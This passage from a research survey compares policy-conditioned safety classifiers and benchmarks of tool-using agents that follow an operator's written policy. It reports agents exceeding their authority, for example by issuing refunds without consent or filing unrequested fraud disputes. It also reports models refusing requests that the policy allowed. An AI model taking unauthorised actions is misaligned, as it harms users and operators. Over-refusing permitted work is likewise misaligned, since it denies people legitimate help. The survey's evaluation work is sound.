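The same trade-off appears in much stronger models. When Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high, the model did little better on separate rules but much better on the harder levels. An operator whose policy has few exceptions can probably do without reasoning and lose little accuracy. If the policy depends on exceptions, an operator who gives up reasoning needs some other way to make the classifier attend to the text.

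### Learning from contradictory policies

Zentropi, a company that sells content-labelling tools, chose training data meant to make its model attend to the policy. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which has 9 billion parameters, takes a policy and a text, and outputs a single token, 1 or 0. It was trained on the same texts under policies that contradict one another. For the furniture shop, one policy might allow sharing a phone number at the customer's request, a second might forbid it altogether, and a third might allow it with any tradesman. Mrs Lind's email would then have different labels in different examples, and the model could only determine the right one from the policy.

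The team wrote a moderate policy for each of seven areas, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales. It then wrote looser and stricter versions and, in some areas, went on to change individual definitions. Areas that went through both steps had 15 to 25 policies each. The method fails if a policy is vague, because the model could then guess from general ideas about what is offensive.

To find vague passages, the team had a language model reword each policy. SafetyKit, a labelling tool built on GPT-4, then applied both wordings to the same texts. People reviewed the texts that got different labels and rewrote the policy, repeating the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. The team also left out rules that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true, though many real policies contain such rules.

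On Zentropi's own test sets, CoPE scored higher than GPT-4o, then a leading general model, on hate speech (91 against 87), sexual content (89 against 82) and toxicity (90 against 75). The two tied on self-harm at 88. Harassment was CoPE's weakest area, at 73. CoPE had not seen the test texts or policy versions before, but they came from the same process as its training data, which favours CoPE.

On Ethos, a hate-speech test from other researchers, CoPE and GPT-4o, which read the policy, both scored 84. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, which use fixed categories, scored 83 and 82. Reading the policy adds almost nothing when an operator's idea of hate speech is close to the usual one. Its value has to come from handling unusual rules, and the main evidence that it does so is Zentropi's own.

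CoPE answers in under 200 milliseconds on an A100, a common data-centre processor, and can run on a single graphics card.

### One question at a time

Shieldstral, which Mistral AI released in August 2026, also gives a one-word verdict, but it takes its policy as a question. An operator supplies a general instruction, which can define what counts as unsafe, then one question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", then the text or image to judge. The model has 3 billion parameters and, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, runs on one graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

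Before a model outputs a word, it gives every possible word a raw score, and Shieldstral's verdict uses the scores for "yes" and "no":

s = exp(z_yes) ÷ (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

For example, if "yes" had a raw score of 2 and "no" had a raw score of 0, s would be about 0.88. The standard cut-off is 0.5, and an operator can raise it to flag less.

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes about 54 million training examples. Most come from publicly available safety datasets with incompatible lists of categories, so the team merged the datasets by turning each category into a yes/no question. The team also had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a closely related one. For example, a text might describe a beating, and the right answer would be "yes" to a question about physical violence and "no" to one about kidnapping.

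Training on examples with conventional category labels helped the model apply new rules, but adding these closely contrasting pairs helped much more. The team tested this on a validation set built from a separately designed list of harms. The base model never answered "yes". Training on the public datasets alone brought its F1 to 61.1, and adding the generated pairs raised it to 84.4. Much of the gain came from finding violations that the earlier version had missed. Blending this model's weights with those of two others raised the score to 88.7.

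In Mistral's comparison, Shieldstral and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b both averaged 84.9 across standard text tests. On a test of unfamiliar categories, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1 and Shieldstral 91.3. Mistral designed that test in the same style as Shieldstral's training data, which may have helped Shieldstral. This makes gpt-oss-safeguard's narrow lead good evidence of its ability, and Shieldstral's close score weaker evidence of its own.

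### Reasoning in hidden steps

Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG), from researchers at Johns Hopkins University, keeps a reasoning stage but doesn't write it out. A larger model first wrote reasoning for about 40,000 training examples, covering the user's intent and which rules applied. LPG replaces that text with ten hidden steps, four for the intent and six for the rules. At each step, the model passes its internal state through a small added network and uses the result as its next input, without choosing a word.

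Training pushes LPG's internal state just before the verdict to match that of a model that has reasoned in full. Without this matching, accuracy on one test fell by nearly 20 points. Training also requires the hidden steps to hold enough information to reproduce a short summary of the written reasoning. The verdict is ordinary text such as "unsafe, policy 4", so an operator learns which clause the model judged to be violated, but not how it reached that verdict.

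To discourage shortcuts, the researchers built the training data so that the model would effectively never see the same list of rules twice. They also tested it on DynaBench, a benchmark of rule lists, after shuffling the lists and sometimes deleting the rule that an item broke. A model trained on the same data without hidden steps scored 68.1 percent, compared with 72.2 percent for ten hidden steps and about 73.1 percent for full written reasoning, which had nearly five times the delay. Ten hidden steps gave about four-fifths of the improvement that full written reasoning did.

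LPG's advantage over other classifiers is less clear than it looks from the average scores. LPG averaged 84.5 percent accuracy on two tests, compared with 76.7 percent for DynaGuard-8B. Nearly all of the lead came from GuardSet-X, where LPG scored 96.9 percent and DynaGuard-8B scored 81.7 percent. LPG had trained on thousands of other examples from GuardSet-X, and a single rule decides each item in that test. On the altered DynaBench, the two were almost level, at 72.2 and 71.8 percent.

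LPG scored an F1 of 77.9 on a web-agent test it had not trained on, compared with 77.0 for a smaller DynaGuard and 87.8 for GPT-4o. The researchers did not compare it with gpt-oss-safeguard. They dropped training examples longer than 800 tokens, so a policy of several pages would be longer than any example LPG trained on.

### Several categories in one pass

Operators usually have more than one rule to check. A classifier that answers one question per pass needs twenty passes to check twenty rules. Putting all the questions into one prompt takes less compute, but according to Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026), the verdict on one policy then affects the verdict on the next.

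Zentropi released CoPE-B-S1 in October 2026 to deal with this. The company trained the model to keep its answers independent, and the model produces all of them in a single pass over the input without generating text. Its server software also processes a fixed policy once and reuses the result for each new item, which should matter most to operators with long policies. On Zentropi's own benchmark for how closely a model follows a given policy, CoPE-B-S1 scored 0.766, compared with 0.634 for its predecessor. Zentropi still suggests rechecking uncertain items one question at a time before taking a serious step such as closing an account.

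PolicyLM, from the company Musubi, is smaller still. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) introduces a version with 1.7 billion parameters that reads a policy and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories, fast enough for live chat. Musubi published the announcement with ROOST, a non-profit that supports open safety tools. The announcement includes no accuracy figures.

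An earlier version with 1 billion parameters is more clearly documented and has severe limits. *PolicyLM-1B*, a page by the hosting company Baseten, warns that the model decides mostly from the content rather than from a close reading of each clause, so operators can't rely on its verdict changing when they edit one rule. The policy and the content must together fit into 2,048 tokens, which is too few for Bluesky's 3,014-word policy alone.

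The model also gives low scores for custom categories, so the recommended cut-off is 0.115, compared with 0.46 for the built-in list of harms. An operator that used a cut-off of 0.5 for custom categories would miss many violations. For the furniture shop, a model like this could pick out emails that contain personal data, but it would be bad at detecting whether Mrs Lind had asked the shop to send one.

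### A test on real posts

Majumdar and colleagues ran a rare outside check on one of these classifiers, using 4,000 Bluesky posts that they labelled by hand. They drew 1,000 of the posts at random, and only 2.7 percent of those broke the rules. Because most ordinary posts are harmless, even a modest rate of false alarms produces far more wrong flags than right ones. The table shows results on the random posts. Precision is the share of flagged posts that broke a rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the model flagged.

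| Classifier | Rules it used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Full policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | Full policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 | Full policy | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Mistral's general model | Full policy | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Full policy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Bluesky's own system | Its own | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Its fixed categories | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
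| Shieldstral | Full policy | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |

Shieldstral flagged 34 percent of the random posts, and 93 percent of those flags were wrong. The general Mistral model that it derives from flagged about 10 percent. The set-up may explain some of this, because Mistral trained Shieldstral on single short questions and the test gave it a long policy with many rules. A higher cut-off might also have helped. The sample had only about 27 rule-breaking posts, so small differences between scores mean little, but this gap is large. A model that does well on tests with a large share of harmful items can still flag too many harmless posts to be usable on ordinary traffic.

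Llama Guard 4, which was trained on fixed categories, improved when given Bluesky's policy instead of its own list, but it still performed much worse than Llama 4, the general model it came from. Adding enforcement details, such as exceptions, to a bare list of labels roughly halved the number of posts the general models flagged and raised their F1 by up to 25 percent.

The team also tested some models with ten typical past decisions for each category and ten harmless posts in place of the detailed written rules. Gemini 3.5 scored 0.59 with the examples and 0.60 with the rules, while Gemma 4 scored 0.47 with the examples and 0.52 with the rules. Some of the other open models did clearly worse with the examples. The examples also made Gemma 4 about six and a half times slower, largely because many of them contained images. For labelling real posts, the written policy was at least as good a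 guide as past decisions and took much less computation to use.

### Combining fast and slow checks

The published speeds show how much faster some designs are than others. The last three rows come from one set of measurements, but the others come from different machines and texts, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Classifier | Before its verdict it produces | Time per item | Figure from |
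|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro, fixed categories | Nothing | 14 ms | Its makers |
| CoPE, 9 billion parameters | Nothing | Under 200 ms | Zentropi |
| DynaGuard-4B | Nothing | 232 ms | LPG's makers |
| LPG | Ten hidden steps | 748 ms | LPG's makers |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | A written chain of thought | 8,383 ms | LPG's makers |

Large general models can be the most accurate, but they are expensive. Labelling the 4,000 Bluesky posts using the full policy cost about $49 with Gemini 3.5 and $63 with GPT-5.6, or between one and two cents a post. A platform with a million posts a day would pay more than $12,000 a day at those prices.

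OpenAI limits computation and delay by sending Safety Reasoner only the items its small classifiers flag. If a 14-millisecond classifier passed one item in twenty to a model that takes 8.4 seconds, the average time would be about 0.43 seconds per item. OpenAI also runs some of the slower checks while the user is reading the answer, and intervenes afterwards if it finds a problem. Ponak and colleagues offer operators a guide to such systems, including how to set the threshold for passing an item on.

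The second model then sees only what the first classifier flags. If the first classifier learned fixed categories and none of them covers an email with a customer's phone number, the email never reaches the model that has read the shop's policy. A small model that takes a policy as input, such as PolicyLM, could be a more flexible first classifier if the operator sets it to flag generously and leaves the exceptions to the second model.

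## When the policy changes: benchmarks and deployment reports

Suppose the furniture shop's manager finds that staff sometimes note "customer agreed by phone" when nobody can confirm the call. The manager adds two words to the clause on customer data:

> Do not share a customer's personal data with third parties unless the customer has asked for it in writing.

The agent may still send Mrs Lind's number to the repair firm if she emails the shop to ask, but no longer if she asks by phone. With a runtime policy, the manager only has to make that edit, while the other routes need new labels or new training examples, and then more training.

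### Counting the work

Suppose a training pool contains 6,000 examples in its "privacy" category, and 1,000 of them concern this clause. With invented numbers, they might divide like this:

| What the example shows | Examples | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent to a third party, no request | 600 | Violation | Violation |
| Data kept in the shop or given to the customer | 250 | Safe | Safe |
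| Data sent after a written request | 90 | Safe | Safe |
| Data sent after a phone request | 40 | Safe | Violation |
| Data sent after a request, form not recorded | 20 | Safe | Unknown |

Only 40 labels are certain to change, but finding them takes longer than changing them. Someone has to reread all 6,000 entries if each records only "privacy", but only 1,000 if each also records the clause behind its label. For the last 20, someone has to go back to the original conversation or drop the example.

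Most of the work is creating new examples. Nobody considered the phrase "in writing" when building the pool, so it contains no examples near the new boundary, such as a text message, a chat with the shop's own agent, an automatically transcribed voicemail, or an email from Mrs Lind's husband. At 50 examples of each, the developer needs 200 new ones, five times the number of changed labels.

A developer who adds new examples but leaves the 40 old labels unchanged takes a larger risk than the number 40 suggests, because those 40 examples are among the few on which the old and new clauses disagree. The ship-dispatcher experiment by Baines and colleagues showed how far a small share of contrary examples can pull a model away from its rules.

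Deliberative alignment leaves more outdated text because its examples include reasoning that restates the rule. Up to 750 chains of thought, from the 600 examples without a request and the 150 with one, could contain some version of "only if she has asked" and teach the old wording. The developer can replace them without human labelling by putting the new clause in the system prompt and rerunning the pipeline, but still needs prompts that mention phone calls and voicemails, and has to train and test the model again. Continuing from the current model takes less compute than starting from the version without safety training, but the current model has already learned the old rule.

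Editing a runtime policy requires no training examples. However, the edit works only if the classifier changes its verdict on phone requests and keeps its other verdicts the same. The classifier also needs a record of how Mrs Lind asked.

### Rules outside the familiar harms

Operators' rules often have little to do with the harms on a fixed list. Air Canada was legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake, but no category in Llama Guard covers refunds. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) cite that case in *DynaGuard* as a reason to train classifiers on a wide range of written policies. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with language models, and combined and reworded them into 40,000 policies with matching conversations. Their test, DynaBench, has 543 handcrafted conversations and uses none of the training rules.

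Classifiers with fixed categories did very badly on DynaBench. Llama Guard 3 averaged an F1 of 72.1 on six ordinary safety tests but scored 13.1 on DynaBench, and WildGuard fell from 80.0 to 20.9. DynaGuard-8B, built by the team that made DynaBench, scored 81.1 on the ordinary tests and 73.1 on DynaBench. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Llama Guard, because the team had to fit each operator's rules into one extra category called "Policy Violations".

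A second experiment is more informative because it changes only the training data. Hoover and colleagues trained the same general model, Qwen3-4B, on different mixtures:

| Training examples | F1 on WildGuard's safety test | F1 on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Safety datasets only | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Varied policies only | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Half of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |
| Half of each, with more examples | 74.5 | 71.8 |

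The safety datasets also came with policy text, because the team had turned the datasets' harm definitions into short rules. A model trained on them had a policy in every input but learned little about applying unfamiliar policies, because the training policies weren't varied enough. The team wrote only 60 policies for the WildGuard data, few enough that a model could learn the familiar harms and ignore the wording.

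Even training on varied policies did not make DynaGuard follow the policy text closely. In the deletion test by Li, Zhao and Xiao, it often kept flagging content after the rule against it was deleted. When they removed the whole list of rules, DynaGuard's F1 fell from 56.6 to below 6 because it called almost everything safe. It evidently needs some rules to flag much, but not necessarily the relevant one. Comparing it with the general model Qwen3-4B in the deletion test may exaggerate the problem, since Qwen3-4B misses most violations even with the full list and so tends to answer "safe" whether or not the rule is there.

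### The same picture under several policies

Two studies of image classifiers kept the content fixed and changed only the policy. One of them, *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), used 62 pairs of images. An image editor had removed the harmful detail from one image in each pair, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled the images under five policies, from one that allows everything to one that forbids even a kiss. The share labelled unsafe ranged from zero to 59 percent, depending on the policy.

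The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-VL, on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. After fine-tuning on the most permissive policy, it scored 100 on that policy and zero on the other four. This case is extreme because every training label was "safe" and the model learned to repeat it. Fine-tuning on the strictest policy raised the score there from 70.3 to 84.4 and lowered the score on the most permissive one from 47.5 to 40.7, a much milder drop than the "severe" one Piao and colleagues describe. Reinforcement learning on the strictest policy raised the score there only to 72.9 and lowered the score on the most permissive one slightly less than fine-tuning did.

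The effect is clearer in QwenGuard-7B, an existing classifier with nine fixed visual categories, which scored 84.6 on its makers' own test but 32.8 across the five policies. The general Qwen2.5-VL model scored 57.1 and 48.7 on the same tests. One of the five policies allows historical and educational displays of firearms, but QwenGuard still marked a revolver in a museum setting as unsafe. Piao and colleagues' best model averaged 49.4 across the policies, barely above the general model, so their method mostly avoided the drop in performance that training on a single policy can cause.

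*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test with 2,000 cases, 265 images and 28 policies. A policy for medical education might allow nudity that a family platform forbids. To make the labels, three vision models listed facts about each image, such as "exposed nudity" or "medical context", and the team settled disagreements by majority vote. A program then applied each policy's rule to those facts, so when an image's label changes between policies, the cause is a specific difference in their written rules.

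The team's main measure, the Policy Shift Score, is the percentage of case pairs in which a model gets both answers right. The two cases in each pair share an image but have different correct answers. Tossing a coin for each answer would score about 25, and a model that always gives both cases the same verdict scores zero.

| Model | F1, first set of policies | F1, second set | Shift score, first set | Shift score, second set |
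|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 29.2 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 61.5 | 54.2 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.5 | 27.0 | 25.7 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0 | 74.2 | 45.4 | 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 85.6 | 47.8 | 79.0 | 50.5 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8 | 67.0 | 73.8 | 70.4 |

The six existing specialised classifiers averaged shift scores between 1.6 and 10.5, far below the score for random guessing. They usually gave an image the same verdict whatever the policy allowed. This failure isn't apparent from an F1 of 61.5, because a classifier can reach that score by recognising alarming pictures.

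PolicyShiftGuard is the team's own classifier. It had trained on policies like those in the first set but not on those in the second, and the smaller version's F1 fell by almost 38 points between them. Part of this drop may come from harder policies, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had trained on neither set and also fell sharply. But Gemini did better on the second set, as did human reviewers, so unfamiliarity probably accounts for much of it. The larger version kept nearly all its ability to change its verdict when the policy changed. (Stronger general models than these have since come out.)

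Much of that ability came from training on pairs. Each pair has the same image with one policy that forbids it and one that allows it. If s is the model's score for "unsafe" and m is the margin that the team wants between the two scores, the added training penalty is

max(0, m − [s(forbidding policy) − s(allowing policy)])

If the margin were 1, scores of 2.0 and 1.7 would give a penalty of 0.7, which would disappear once the gap between the scores reached 1. The larger model's average F1 was 76.9 with this penalty and 59.2 without it. Before training on these examples it was 72.9, so training without the penalty lowered the score. Correct labels on individual cases were therefore not enough, and the model needed a direct comparison between the two policies. For the shop, the equivalent pair would be the email that followed Mrs Lind's phone call, judged once under the old clause and once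 under the new one.

### New prohibitions and new exceptions

A policy edit can forbid something previously allowed or allow something previously forbidden, and classifiers don't handle the two equally well. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, tests a classifier of text and images and reports results for the two kinds of edit separately. The team trained the classifier with counterfactual labels, where the same input has different correct verdicts under different policies. It edited existing rules, for instance by widening them or adding an exemption, and relabelled the same content to match. It also varied whether the classifier saw the full rules, a summary or a single rule.

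The test has 2,000 cases, 500 for each combination of the old and the new verdict. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Verdict under the default rules → under the supplied rules | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard, direct answer | SingGuard, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe → unsafe | 52.4 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Safe → safe | 94.4 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Unsafe → safe | 73.8 | 68.0 | 72.2 |
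| Safe → unsafe | 38.0 | 54.2 | 57.0 |
| Average | 64.7 | 72.0 | 74.2 |

SingGuard did better than the general Qwen model wherever the correct answer was "unsafe" and slightly worse wherever it was "safe". Part of its advantage therefore comes from flagging more content, although its gains were much larger than its losses. Even with reasoning, it caught only 57 percent of newly forbidden content, the category that the manager's amendment falls into. At these rates, Qwen would block about 15 of the 40 emails that followed phone requests, and SingGuard about 23. The shop's emails differ from the test material, so these numbers only illustrate how much a model can miss after the policy text is edited.

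SingGuard writes "safe" or "unsafe", then its reasoning, then a final answer. The SingGuard team also noted that, after supervised training, the reasoning could simply justify the first word. During reinforcement learning, the team therefore left that word out of the update and rewarded the final answer, so that the model could be rewarded for correcting itself. Accuracy on the changed rules rose from 70.9 to 74.2 percent after this stage. Reasoning took 7.28 seconds per item, against 0.43 for a direct answer. A mixed mode, which reasons only when the first word is uncertain, took 0.67 seconds and was almost as accurate.

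Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a classifier with 28 built-in categories. In the prompt, an operator can add new categories and widen or narrow existing ones. The prompt lists the built-in categories only by name, because the model learned their definitions in training. On a test with new e-commerce rules, such as a ban on goods that infringe intellectual property, the model reached an F1 of 0.91. On a test that widened or narrowed existing categories, it reached 0.75, and about a third of its flags were wrong.

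The other models showed the same pattern. On the second test, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b raised nearly one wrong flag for every correct one. Qwen3-32B with written reasoning was the best model on both tests, at 0.95 and 0.77. The most likely explanation is that the models kept flagging content that an operator had narrowed a category to allow. A model can apply a new rule from its text alone, but a change of scope requires it to revise a definition it already holds. An operator is probably safer writing out the whole amended rule than adding "except when the request is in writing" to a category called "personal privacy". YuFeng-XGuard's small, fast version was not trained on changing policies, so operators who choose it for speed give up some ability to adapt the policy.

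### Changing what the model itself may write

Classifiers can only judge or block an answer. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) changes what the chat model writes by training it to follow a "safety config", a description in the system prompt of what the model may and may not produce. The paper's handwritten test, CoSApien, has five configs with 40 prompts each. One config, for a game developer, allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. Another, for a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, forbids alcoholic drinks. The prompts ask for allowed content, forbidden content, or a mixture.

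Each answer gets a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, which is made negative if the answer violates the config. A helpful answer might score 0.8 under a config that allows it and −0.8 under one that doesn't, while a refusal scores zero. This penalises violations more heavily than OpenAI's safe-completion reward, under which a severe violation scores no worse than a useless answer.

On a larger test, putting the config in GPT-4o-mini's prompt lowered its score from 0.281 to 0.251, and adding five examples lowered it to 0.222. With examples in its prompt, Llama 3.1 8B still refused a public prosecutor's question about why the victims in a case were all male students of colour, although the config allowed it. A version trained only with supervised fine-tuning wrote the publisher a story about a bar serving beer and wine, which the config did not allow. The fully trained model set its story in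 a bar that sells juice, coffee and tea. It also did well on configs that were not in its training data.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones follow long instructions much better, so the scores are a poor guide to how much extra training a model needs today. The safeguards that Zhang and colleagues suggest remain relevant. They propose that the model provider review each config before using it and accept configs only from authorised people. If anyone with access to the prompt can change the policy, they can also quickly remove a protection.

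### Policy changes in live products

The most prominent account from production is OpenAI's. The company reports that it can update the policies of Safety Reasoner, its internal policy-conditioned classifier, faster than it could retrain a classifier, but it gives no figure for either. When OpenAI releases a new model, it often starts with stricter policies and uses more computing power to apply them, then adjusts the policies as it learns which risks appear in practice. Because the policies start strict, many of those adjustments presumably loosen a rule, the kind of change after which models in the YuFeng-XGuard test raised many false alarms.

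This flexibility adds a cost to every item, because the model has to read the policy each time, whereas retraining costs money once per policy change. If retraining costs R and reading the policy adds c per item, the runtime policy is cheaper when the operator checks fewer than R ÷ c items between changes. In a hypothetical case where new labels and training cost $20,000 and reading the policy adds one cent per item, the break-even point is two million items. A small shop would probably never check that many between changes, but a large platform could do so in a day or two.

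The small classifiers that select content for Safety Reasoner also limit the effect of editing the policy. The shop's amendment would cause no problem, because a first classifier that looks for personal data would send the email to Safety Reasoner regardless of how Mrs Lind had asked. A new rule against promising refunds might need a new first classifier, with its own labels.

Policy changes also make old test data unreliable. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on content it had labelled for a 2022 paper, it had to adapt one of its current policies to account for changes made since the labelling. With a classifier that reads the policy, testers can at least adjust the wording to fit the old labels.

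*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes how a team can release such an edit in stages. Each agent has its own policy, and many agents share one classifier. The team copies the policy, changes the copy, and tests it on three sets of examples: one of clear cases, one of attacks and difficult boundary cases, and one sampled from live traffic. The new version then runs in shadow, meaning the system records its verdicts and compares them with the active policy's without acting on them. If the new version passes, the team first applies it to a limited share of traffic; otherwise the old policy stays in force.

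This process still requires a little of the relabelling that a runtime policy was meant to avoid. The shop's set of clear cases might include a phone request labelled "allowed", so a classifier that correctly applied the amendment would fail the test. Someone has to update that label before testing, though the shop would need perhaps a few dozen test cases instead of thousands of training examples. Comparing the two policies in shadow is especially useful here, because nearly every disagreement should involve a request that was not in writing, and any other disagreement is a side effect of the edit.

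*LiSA* (2026) proposes updating the rules from users' reports of wrong decisions. The classifier stays fixed while the system periodically revises a memory of written policies, using broad rules only when enough reports support them and narrower ones where reports conflict. This avoids repeated training, but it also lets the effective policy change without an operator editing it. If enough customers complained that the shop had ignored their phone requests, the system could learn an exception that undid the manager's amendment. An operator would need to review the memory as carefully as the policy itself.

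Changes to a policy taught in training are harder to follow from outside. Anthropic's 2026 usage policy has publication and effective dates, but those apply to customers and don't show when a model or classifier changed. OpenAI's rewritten rule on illicit behaviour reached users in August 2025 with GPT-5, which also differed from its predecessor in many other ways. To measure how long a change takes to reach a model, an outsider would need to know when the company settled the new wording and when a model first followed it.

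OpenAI's comparison with retraining also depends on whether retraining includes collecting and checking new labels. If the labels already exist, retraining a classifier as small as HiveTraceGuard-Pro takes only hours, so most of the time OpenAI saves probably comes from skipping that step. Pipelines that generate labelled examples from a written policy shorten this step too, but OpenAI's account does not compare Safety Reasoner with such a pipeline.

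The account also omits error rates before and after an edit, so readers can't tell whether a change affected only the intended cases or how many harmless requests the strict early policies blocked. A company could publish that evidence without revealing its detailed rules by reporting how many verdicts changed in shadow testing and what share of those changes human reviewers judged correct.

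## Tool-using agents given an operator's policy: task benchmarks

An agent can break a policy by acting in the wrong order or skipping a step. Suppose the furniture shop requires its agent to look up an order and get the customer's agreement before issuing a refund. An agent that refunds the right amount to the right person without asking has broken the rule, even though neither the refund nor any of its messages would look harmful.

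*PROBE* (2026) reports that typical breaches by agents include calling a tool with an unsafe argument, changing records without the required confirmation, and breaking a disclosure rule over several turns. A harm category such as "fraud" doesn't capture these well, because a refund is the same subject whether or not the customer agreed to it. Even AgentDoG's label for procedural deviation doesn't identify which procedure the agent deviated from.

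*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that pass the check at every step but violate the policy as a whole. One type is the "cumulative sum violation". If the shop's agent may refund up to €100 without a manager, three €80 refunds on the same sofa would each pass, but their €240 total would exceed the limit.

### τ-bench and its successors

The best-known test of agents under a company policy is τ-bench, which the company Sierra released in 2024. A language model plays a customer. The agent has the policy in its instructions and uses tools to read and change a database. *MUA-RL* (2025) reports that τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with rules such as limits on cancelling orders and a requirement to confirm exchanges. The policies are only a few pages long. At the end of a task, a program compares the database with the one the correct actions would have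 produced.

The benchmark also measures reliability with pass^k, the chance that an agent solves a task in all of k attempts. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61 percent of retail tasks on one attempt but only about 25 percent in all of eight. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved about 2 percent of them in all eight attempts (0.61 to the eighth power), so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

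*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer also uses tools. By 2026, the best models routinely solved more than 80 percent of the airline, retail and telecom tasks on the first attempt, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*.

Some of the old airline scores were also unreliable. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictions in the policy, so an agent could follow the written rules and still fail one of these tasks. Princeton now reports its main results on the other 26, and Sierra has corrected many of the original tasks in its latest release, τ³-bench.

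That release also includes a much harder banking domain. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) replaces the short policy with a library of internal procedures and product documents that the agent has to search. The library has 698 documents (about 195,000 tokens), and each task draws on 18.6 documents on average. GPT-5.2 had the best score at launch in March 2026, 25.5 percent on the first attempt, and GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4 percent. In the newest results, on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page, Qwen3.8 Max is first at 51.3 percent and Grok 4.6 is second at 50.7 percent. Artificial Analysis ran its own tests, so part of the rise may come from a different set-up.

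Finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty. At launch, the best score was only about 40 percent even when Sierra gave the agent those documents. Sierra also found that many models took the expected actions and then added unrequested ones, such as filing a fraud dispute when ordering a replacement card.

### Failed tasks and broken rules

A check on the final database doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error. An agent fails the task whether it forgets to replace the card or replaces it and also files a dispute nobody authorised. The check can also miss a breach, because a refund leaves the same database whether or not the customer agreed to it.

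The number of breaches that a check of the final database misses varies a good deal. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) reports that only 10 of 189 successful airline runs broke a rule when nothing blocked the agent's calls, because a forbidden change usually also makes the final database wrong, so the run fails. It also cites another team's airline runs with Google's Gemma 4, in which 17 of 98 successful runs broke a clause. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) relabelled τ³-bench runs clause by clause and found at least one breach in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and in 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both models are small, and these counts include failed runs.

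Other benchmarks score compliance separately. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) attaches short policies, drawn from 3,057 templates, to 375 office tasks on websites. Its main score, completion under policy, counts a task only if the agent finished it without a breach. Agents built on GPT-4o finished up to 34 percent of the tasks, but breached a policy in more than a third of those. About 70 percent of the violations involved acting without the user's consent or not strictly following instructions.

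*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) applies a similar standard to 648 tasks. Eight models attempted each task four times, and on average 33.7 percent of attempts finished the job without crossing a boundary. The paper also checked that the tasks could be completed this way. At least one attempt did so on 86 percent of the tasks, and there were only 35 tasks where every successful attempt broke a rule.

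*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) has 165 customer-management tasks that forbid particular actions, arguments or changes to records. Across sixteen models, 91.2 percent of attempts broke none of these prohibitions, and most failures came from required work that the agent left undone. An agent that does very little will also break few prohibitions, so a high compliance rate is hard to interpret without a completion rate.

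Leading models still make mistakes when the records contradict a request. In one of the 41 tasks in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), the company has approved a 20 percent service credit according to a comment, but the staff's note records a refusal. Each such task has a "safe twin" in which the records support the request (here, the staff did approve the credit), and refusing it counts as a violation. The four best of 19 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, committed violations in 22 to 24 percent of the runs they answered. Violations include false claims and unsupported promises as well as breaches of a stated policy.

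*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 with and without the policy in its instructions, using requests designed to lead the agent into a breach. The agent always had permission to use the tool in question, so it had to check details such as the amount of a transfer or the owner of a record. Without the policy, violating calls went through in over 98 percent of these episodes. With it, they went through in between 13 and 15 percent, but the agent also refused about 9 percent of harmless requests.

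### Policies as long as a company handbook

Real operators may have far longer policies than τ-bench's airline. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, or roughly 8,000 to 79,000 tokens, which industry experts had adapted from real ones. The 65 tasks cover finance, insurance, logistics, medical billing and human resources. Each task changes some of the handbook's important details, such as who may authorise a dismissal, so that a model can't rely on a version it has seen before. The requests are short and ordinary, such as "handle today's emails according to the handbook".

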